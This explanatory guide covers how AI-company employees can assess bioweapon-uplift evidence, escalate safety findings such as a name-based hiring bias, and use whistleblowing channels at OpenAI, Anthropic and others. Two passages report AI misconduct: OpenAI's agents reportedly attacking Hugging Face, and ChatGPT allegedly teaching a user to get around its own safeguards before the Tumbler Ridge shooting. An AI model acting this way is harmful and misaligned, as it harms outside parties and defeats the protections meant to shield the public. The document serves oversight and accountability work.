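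Counting refusals as right answers can move a model across a threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and 85.0% with refusals counted as right. OpenAI treats 80% as an indication of High capability, one level below Critical, the top level in its safety framework. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) also reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63.3% without refusals counted as right. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, so most of the difference between their scores probably reflects how often each model refused. If a colleague cites a low score as proof that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, the employee should ask how many questions it refused.

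### Does it help more than a web search?

An uplift trial compares what one group of people achieves with the internet alone to what another group achieves with the internet and an AI model. Anthropic ran one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

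Making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what 153 people with minimal lab experience could do in a laboratory. Participants had eight weeks to complete, without guidance, five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

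Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

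Because completion rates were so low, they added an analysis that pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

A sceptical manager can cite this trial to say that leading models, even with their classifiers off, did not help novices finish the work, and that a tripling of success on a typical task looks unlikely. A worried employee can answer that the central estimate is an increase of about 40%, and that the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Both quote the trial correctly. It is decent evidence against very large uplift for novices from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that the uplift was zero.

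It is also weak evidence about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one task. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), so poor practical skills may explain fewer of the failures than first appeared.

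Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This suggests a new trial would find more uplift. But the 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% implies.

Researchers disagree about how far a lack of practical skill holds a novice back. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions have been available for decades and that people learn lab work through repeated failure under a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that inexperience is a poor safeguard because some forms of misuse need only basic lab skills. The trial partly supports both views. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits Olvera's view that people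 learn by watching. But 55% of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor.

Small trials can also give false reassurance. Reflection, another AI developer, compared how much its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, although it acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. An employee who finds such a conclusion in a draft should ask, as with a small paired-prompt test, how large an effect the trial could have detected.

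Comparing a new model with a rival model can show how much risk its release adds to what is already available. But if every developer does this, the help models give with weapons could grow with each release without any single trial showing a large increase.

### Acting before there is proof

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for proof that their models help people make weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, a precautionary High rating for biology. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific training make weapons.

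Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. As hugobowne explains in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, released later, as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections.

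The higher threshold is harder to judge. In the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident of this.

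These ratings affect what an employee has to prove. At the lower weapons threshold, it may be enough to show that the company cannot rule out uplift. Once the model has that rating, more evidence that it helps novices may not change the rating, so evidence of a gap in the safeguards is more useful. At the higher threshold, the employee has to persuade people who have already judged that the model does not meet it.

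The company can also reword a threshold. CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet. An employee whose finding meets the old wording but not the new should quote both.

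Some tests have no threshold. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory largely on its own. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI says it does not yet know what result would indicate a concerning level of uplift. An employee alarmed by the score would have to argue for a threshold as well as for her reading of the result.

### Evidence that few people may see

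Unlike the engineer with the CVs, an employee who has obtained usable weapons advice cannot send her results to just anyone in the company, because that could spread the advice. She can split her report in two. The general part gives the model version, settings, number of attempts, failure rate and a specialist's verdict. The restricted part contains the prompts and answers, and only people who need them should have access.

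This makes it harder for her to persuade others of the concern. Her manager may have to rely on a specialist to judge how serious it is, and a single unconvinced specialist can end the discussion. As in the CV test, a second, independent grader helps.

Outsiders see even less. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous, non-public information from a version of the model without safeguards. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI published their overall conclusion, that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel threats, but said publishing specific findings could be dangerous. That is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy would also protect a company that had misread its results.

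Anthropic redacts its public risk reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of the redactions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* is an outside assessment, based on public evidence, of Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. Such a review can expose a weak method, but it cannot detect when an expert has misjudged an answer that nobody else is allowed to read.

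Outside testers with privileged access can do more, as SecureBio did when it found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might eventually provide another check, though if it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it will be testing the products of two of its funders. *Silicon meets DNA*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from the two companies.

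### When the concern is about a user

Sometimes the concern is how a particular person is using the model. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Staff who find such an account must decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the authorities, often without knowing who the person is or what they intend.

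In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, and some wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police, and the company's leaders decided not to contact them. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* notes that the Journal relied on anonymous sources.

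OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar is believed to have killed eight people, most of them at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company confirmed it had considered a referral in 2025. It said its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no planning that met this threshold.

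There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Suppose that one in a thousand flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker, and that reviewers wrongly suspect 5% of the other users. Even if they recognised every attacker, they would report about 50 harmless people for each one. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police contact could cause.

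But requiring the danger to be imminent is a very strict test. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had correctly predicted it could still have decided that the danger was not imminent. Police also had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. They might have read the messages differently from employees who knew only the account, although nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

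Several lawsuits have since alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). If the allegation is true, a team responsible for the company's public image and political relations overruled the people who assessed the danger.

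OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly, and the company promised safety reforms. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI in California, alleges that the company never made those reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Vennavally-Rao reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) that, according to a journalist who obtained some of the conversations, ChatGPT taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the case also involved a fault in the model, which any employee who saw those exchanges could have reported separately, whatever the company decided about calling the police.

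## Raising a finding in the release process: who reviews and who decides

The engineer with the CVs would normally take her result first to whoever ran the last round of post-training. That person can repeat the test on earlier versions of the model and may be able to fix the fault without asking anyone. If a fix would take time or make the model worse at something else, the decision goes to whoever runs the launch, and then to the executives who approve it. Most concerns probably follow this route, and many end at the first step. An employee who has to go further can get opinions on a release from several people, but very few people have the authority to stop it.

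### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test every frontier model before its public release for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model is below the thresholds or has crossed one, or it can call for more evidence, such as red-teaming by experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones.

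The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. It appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint someone who objected too often.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The directors also have some protection from commercial pressure. According to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required, as a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, that the new corporation's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on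 safety. But this protection helps only if a decision reaches the directors, and an employee cannot assume that they have seen her result.

Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details. The summary covers the tracked capabilities, so it would be more useful to someone with a weapons finding than to the engineer with the CVs.

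OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The advisory group may also review these decisions. Finding a fault at the first review leaves much more time to fix it than finding it the week before launch.

It is less clear who does the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework. An employee there should ask who is currently responsible for the relevant test before relying on an old document or organisation chart.

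### Anthropic

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under it, staff wrote a report on what a new model could do, and the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. OpenAI's advisory group, by contrast, only makes recommendations.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has updated it three times since. The new version relies on risk reports that cover all of Anthropic's deployed models. The company publishes these reports every three to six months and shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can, over time, appoint most of the board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report,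 and it approves the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

These powers give the Trust a good view of the risks, but they do not let it stop a particular launch. A fault that an employee finds ten days before a launch also might not appear in a regular report for months. Anthropic does not state in its public changelog whether the Responsible Scaling Officer still shares the final decision, so an employee would need to check the current policy to see who decides.

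In another update, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. An employee concerned about discrimination or political slant can therefore ask for a pause without showing that the model has crossed a threshold.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. An employee at any of them needs to find out who tests the model, who makes a recommendation, who decides, who can overrule them, and what the board receives. A committee's title is a poor guide to its authority, since a "safety council" may be able to stop a launch or may only write a memo about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, some of them on governance, and provides an outside basis for comparing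 the companies' arrangements.

### Which harms can hold up a release

OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Discrimination in hiring is plausible, and the CV test measures it. It would not directly kill anyone, and the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions only if many employers relied on the model for years. The harm is not new, because recruiters discriminated long before language models existed. The developer can retrain the model, but that would not give the rejected applicants their jobs.

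Political slant falls outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for similar reasons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and now handles it through a ban on using its products for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a lower bar for severity and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach to this exploratory and prefers to monitor use after release. A campaign that uses a model to deceive voters is also a different problem from a model that writes slightly better essays for one party.

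| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Does a threshold tie it to safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds | Yes, at both companies |
| Discrimination in answers | Behaviour standards and research on bias | Research and system-card tests | No |
| Political slant in answers | Model Spec and a published bias test | Even-handedness tests and a published constitution for Claude | No |
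| Use of a model to manipulate voters | Exploratory category, mainly monitoring after release | Assessed under a separate legal compliance framework | Not at OpenAI, and not in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

Under its framework, OpenAI cannot release a model with High capability in biology until the model's safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

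OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a threshold affecting a developer's decisions, though for cyberattacks and not weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this evidence as one reason the company slowed its work, including a two-week pause in some training. The other reason was an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra needed stronger safeguards for release.

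Behaviour standards have less force. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026 and acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A manager can therefore agree that a model departs from the standard and still see no reason to delay the model's release.

Usage policies mostly put duties on customers. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's new policy requires high-risk uses of Claude, particularly in health, law and finance, to include a person with the authority to change its recommendations. A similar rule for hiring would help only if the recruiter also looked at the CVs the model rejected.

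An employee can still get a release delayed over discrimination or slant, because the chief executive can delay one for any reason.

### Should safety reviewers have a veto?

A safety group with a veto can stop a release even if the chief executive wants to go ahead. The main argument for a veto is independence, because executives who have promised investors or customers a launch date are badly placed to judge whether a fault justifies missing it. A veto also makes the review more credible. Employees have more reason to report a finding to a group that can act on it, and outsiders have more reason to believe a clean result.

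One argument for limiting the group to advice is that the chief executive answers for the whole company, including the harm a delay can do to users as well as shareholders. Keeping the old model for another month does some harm if it is worse than the new one at recognising a user in crisis. A safety group would probably be blamed for a dangerous release but not for a needless delay, so it might block releases too often. A veto would also be a weak check if the chief executive chooses who holds it.

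Developers can give some staff limited power to stop work, as OpenAI already does during training. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A pause does little harm because the teams can restart the training run.

A safety group could have a similar power to hold a release for two or three days while the chief executive reads its objection and replies in writing, with a copy to the board. This seems better than either extreme because the chief executive would still decide, but would have to see the evidence first.

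### The escalation memo

When an employee escalates a safety concern, OpenAI aims to check that the right people are deciding and that they have enough information. A good one-page memo, with the prompts and data attached, makes that easy.

Suppose the engineer has tested 1,000 different CVs, once under each set of names, and found the same rates as before, 30% and 22%. The launch is ten days away, and recruitment customers are expected to run 50,000 applications a week from the affected group through the model. She tested only borderline CVs, so she should not apply the eight-point gap to all 50,000. If one application in five is borderline, the model would make about 800 fewer recommendations a week (50,000 × 0.2 × 0.08).

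| Part of the memo | What she writes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Changing only the name cuts interview recommendations from 30% to 22% | An argument about whether the model is "racist" |
| Reproducible evidence | 1,000 CVs under both sets of names, with the prompts, settings and model version attached | A colleague testing another version and finding nothing |
| Severity and frequency | About 800 lost recommendations a week, with the assumptions stated | Readers dismissing the fault as trivial or imagining something far worse |
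| Rule | The company's own standard on equal treatment, and customers' duties under employment law; no safety threshold applies | A reviewer rejecting the memo because it claims a breach that did not happen |
| Decision requested | Keep recruitment customers on the current model until the gap closes | A sympathetic reply that changes nothing |
| Decider | The launch lead, by name | Several people each assuming that another will decide |
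| Date | Friday noon, five days before launch | The launch going ahead because nobody replied |
| Proposed fix | Retrain, then retest until the 95% interval for the gap stays below two points | An open-ended delay, or an argument about when the fault counts as fixed |

The memo should also state what could be wrong with the result. OpenAI asks that its own safeguards reports include notable limitations, and a manager will trust the engineer more if she points out the weaknesses first. Here, the weakest number is the share of borderline applications, which is a guess.

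An employee reporting a weapons finding can name the relevant threshold or safeguard in one line and put the model's dangerous answers in a restricted attachment. An employee reporting political slant needs more space to state the rule, because it includes her standard of neutrality.

### Ten days before release

The team lead repeats the test on the version from before the last round of post-training and finds a gap of only one point. The last round therefore probably caused the fault. He could go back to the earlier version, but the same round also made the model much better at coding, which is the main reason for the launch. The memo goes to the launch lead, who has several choices:

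- Block the release. This would keep a useful model from everyone because of a fault in one use, which is hard to justify if retraining can fix it.
- Delay the release for two weeks and retrain. This protects every applicant, including those whose CVs a small business pastes into a chat window, but the company misses its date.
- Limit access by keeping recruitment firms on the current model. This is cheap, but the company cannot identify every customer who screens CVs.
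- Add a filter that removes names before the model reads a CV. The company can do this in its own hiring product, but a school or a club can still suggest an applicant's ethnicity.
- Release the model and disclose the gap in the system card. Careful customers can then avoid using it for hiring, but many recruiters will never read a system card.

The best choice depends on who uses the model for hiring. If nearly all of that use comes through a few recruitment firms, the launch lead can keep those firms on the current model, disclose the gap and retrain while everyone else gets the new model on time. If most of it comes through ordinary accounts, limiting access would protect few applicants, so a delay is much easier to defend.

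If the launch lead refuses, the engineer can send the memo, with the launch lead's reasons attached, to the executive who approves the release. The executive may read it and still decide to launch. The engineer may think this is wrong, but someone with the authority to decide has now seen the evidence. The engineer can then accept the decision or use a formal reporting channel.

She would have more influence at OpenAI if she had evidence that the model gave usable weapons advice. If the model had High capability in biology and her result showed that its safeguards were failing, the launch lead could not simply accept the risk. The advisory group would have to consider whether the safeguards were still sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate would make the final decision.

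### Six weeks after release

Suppose the engineer instead finds the same gap after the model has been in use for six weeks. She estimates that the model has already made about 4,800 fewer recommendations for the affected group, and that the number grows by 800 every week. A slow reply that might have delayed the launch before release now lets the harm continue, so she should ask for a temporary measure at once and a permanent fix later.

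The quickest temporary measure is to move recruitment customers back to the old model, if it is still available. Otherwise the company can remove applicants' names in its own hiring product and advise other customers to stop using the model to screen applicants. Withdrawing the model entirely would end the harm fastest, but it would disrupt thousands of customers who use it for other work. That would be excessive for this fault, though it could be right for a model that reliably gave usable weapons advice and whose filters had failed.

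Disclosure matters more at this stage. A warning before release helps customers avoid the fault, but six weeks after release some of them may also need to reconsider applicants they have turned down. The memo should ask for a date by which the company will tell customers, because lawyers and the communications team may both want to revise the message first.

She also has to find someone else to make the decision, since the launch team may have moved on to the next model. At OpenAI, an employee's report can start the process for AI safety incidents, in which staff assess how serious the problem is, contain it if necessary and look for the cause. The process covers more than the incidents OpenAI must report by law, but someone would still have to decide that a gap between CVs counts as an incident.

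A finding about weapons help has a clearer route. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working, its framework requires it to check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient. In urgent cases, the Safety Advisory Group can fast-track its review. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI must also update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

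After the company retrains the model, the engineer should repeat her test on CVs that weren't used in the retraining. The model may have learned to treat the retraining CVs equally while still marking down other applicants for their names.

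## Formal reporting channels and how they handle a safety concern

If the executive reads the engineer's memo about the CVs and launches the model anyway, the engineer can still use the company's formal reporting channel, which exists for concerns that managers have not resolved. The response depends on how the company classifies the concern. At OpenAI, an employee who reports a fraudulent expense claim can expect an investigation, while one who reports a biased model will normally get a review of whether the right people made the decision.

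### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the report to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator decides the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager. If the allegations are serious, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

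At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to Compliance, whose staff review it with subject experts. They check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision in question with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people and take no further action, or they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

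| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI tries to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Who does the work | An investigator | Compliance staff and subject experts |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days | No stated deadline |
| News of progress | Within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | When the review ends |
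| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some kinds of complaint | None promised |

OpenAI classes biased outputs as a safety concern, so the CV finding would normally get the safety review. The reviewers could accept every number in the engineer's memo and still close the case, because the executive had the authority to launch and had read the evidence. This review can add less when the engineer has already escalated the concern thoroughly.

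The employee's case would be stronger if the launch lead had told the executive about "a minor fairness issue" and left out the 800 lost recommendations a week. Her report should therefore focus on what the executive did not know, because repeating that the decision was wrong is unlikely to help.

OpenAI treats safety concerns differently because judging them takes a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That is a fair reason. An investigator can find out who deleted a file, but is no better placed than the launch lead to judge whether an eight-point gap justifies a delay. Still, the review could examine more than procedure. An expert who had no part in the launch could rerun the test and tell the executive whether the launch lead's reasons hold up, without accusing anyone.

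A safety problem can also be misconduct. OpenAI counts any breach of a law on AI safety as misconduct, but it counts a breach of its own AI safety policies only if the breach was intentional. For example, if a team forgets to run a weapons test that the Preparedness Framework requires, that is a safety concern, but if the team leader knowingly skips the test to meet a deadline, it is misconduct and OpenAI should investigate.

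An employee will rarely know whether she has seen a deliberate breach or a difference of opinion. She doesn't have to prove which it was, since OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred. But she should include any evidence about intent, such as a message showing that the team leader knew the test was compulsory, and ask Compliance to treat the report as both. Otherwise Compliance could mistake a deliberate breach for a difference of opinion.

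If a manager demotes the engineer because of her memo, OpenAI should investigate the demotion as misconduct, but it would only review the biased outputs. She could win the case about her job without OpenAI changing the model.

The policy also covers contractors, but OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contracted data rater who finds slanted rating instructions could report them directly to OpenAI if OpenAI employees wrote them.

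### What changed from the 2024 version

The 13-page 2026 policy replaced a three-page version from October 2024. Under the old version, OpenAI sent concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so the engineer's complaint might have gone back to the launch team. Her report now goes to Compliance, which can take it as far as a board committee, and this is an improvement. The old version also set no deadlines and let the company decide case by case whether to tell employees what happened to their reports.

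The new version also dropped some provisions that helped employees. The old version listed breaches of AI safety policy as examples of what to report, without requiring that they be intentional. It also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, and the new version has no such sentence. Instead, OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify people who use its Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Without that metadata, a technical search should not identify a reporter, but a manager could still try to find out by asking around.

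In 2024, OpenAI asked employees not to conduct their own review or investigation, because this could compromise the company's. It has since deleted that request, which helps the engineer, because a cautious employee might have read it as a reason not to run a second batch of CVs.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the new text with 13 recommendations that the group had made on the old one. It finds that OpenAI addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five most critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision before it received them. AIWI calls the result the most comprehensive public policy of any frontier developer, but lists several gaps:

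- An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal.
- The policy has no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.
- OpenAI promises to get a reporter's consent before disclosing her identity only in the appendix for the European Union.
- Nothing in the policy commits OpenAI to measuring how well the system works.

This was a preliminary assessment of a document. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may already do some of these things in practice.

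### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reporting policy covers employees and board members, and seems to cover research partners and outside testers too, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that provides reporting hotlines. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to its president if they concern the officer's own behaviour.

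This officer knows the framework, so he can quickly tell whether a missed test is a breach. But under an earlier version of the framework, he shared the decision on whether a model was safe enough to release. An employee who reports that Anthropic released a model without a required safeguard may therefore be asking him to judge his own approval, even if she does not accuse him of anything. If he approved the release, she would do better to send the report to the president and explain why.

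No hotline can guarantee anonymity. It can hide an employee's name and computer from the company, but the details in her report may still identify her. If only four people saw a test result, a report that quotes it probably came from one of them. The engineer with the CVs has already signed a memo about her result, so people would have little doubt that she sent an anonymous report on the same subject. An employee who wants to stay anonymous has to decide this before she raises the matter openly, which is awkward because OpenAI wants most safety concerns to start with an open discussion.

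Anthropic has also changed what counts as a breach since December 2025 by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticises Anthropic and three competitors for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused can no longer rely on a pledge it has withdrawn. She has to find a breach of the current policy or argue for a better one, and the anonymous channel handles only breaches.

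In its July 2026 description of its reporting channels, Anthropic still reserves the anonymous one for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. That policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, while a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers nuclear and radiological ones. It isn't obvious which channel should take a finding about nuclear weapons, so an employee would have to ask.

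Discrimination and political slant both fall outside the thresholds, so an employee concerned about either would normally use Anthropic's general forum for safety suggestions, which the company does not describe as anonymous. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may also protect her, since the company said in a late 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that the policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been violated. But AIWI notes that Anthropic handles breaches of the law and other misconduct under policies it had not published, so outsiders cannot check how those policies apply to a biased model.

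### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is public about the other companies. The table lists the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for governance and accountability, alongside what the companies told the institute in late 2025 or what the institute found in their public documents. The grades are based on four indicators, three about whistleblowing and one about company structure.

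| Company | Concerns its policy covers | Anonymous reports | Deadlines | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns, misleading claims about AI | Yes, with technical protection | No answer | B |
| OpenAI | The same, except misleading claims | Yes, with technical protection | None at the time; added in 2026 for misconduct | C |
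| Google DeepMind | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to finish | C− |
| Meta | No survey answers in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | D+ |
| xAI | Breaches of law only | Yes, with no technical protection specified | None | F |

Google DeepMind's survey answers describe the strictest timetable, under which an employee may escalate a concern internally or to a regulator if the company misses a deadline. However, the public document it cited was Google's code of conduct, and the detailed policies are internal. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. That evaluation covers Google as a whole, but it is a reason not to accept the survey answers without checking them.

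xAI described a much narrower system. Employees could report to a manager, human resources, the legal department or a public authority, and the policy did not specifically prohibit any of seven forms of retaliation on the survey's list, including dismissal and demotion. Because it covered only breaches of law, an employee with a concern like Devin Kim's would have had to argue that Grok's answers were illegal. That is possible for some kinds of discrimination, but difficult for an answer that merely might help someone build a bomb.

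Meta was the only American company that declined to take part in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta answered in 2026 but xAI did not. Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy.

After Meta's 2026 answers, the Future of Life Institute judged its policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. This probably refers at least partly to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical book about the company. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* An employee deciding whether to trust the internal channel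 would reasonably give more weight to how Meta treated her than to the wording of a policy.

Neither the index nor AIWI's ratings cover Microsoft, so its employees have no grade to compare with these.

The companies answered the survey themselves and can overstate the protection they offer. The Future of Life Institute asked whether each policy protected employees who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, full protection, but mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note. Its current policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

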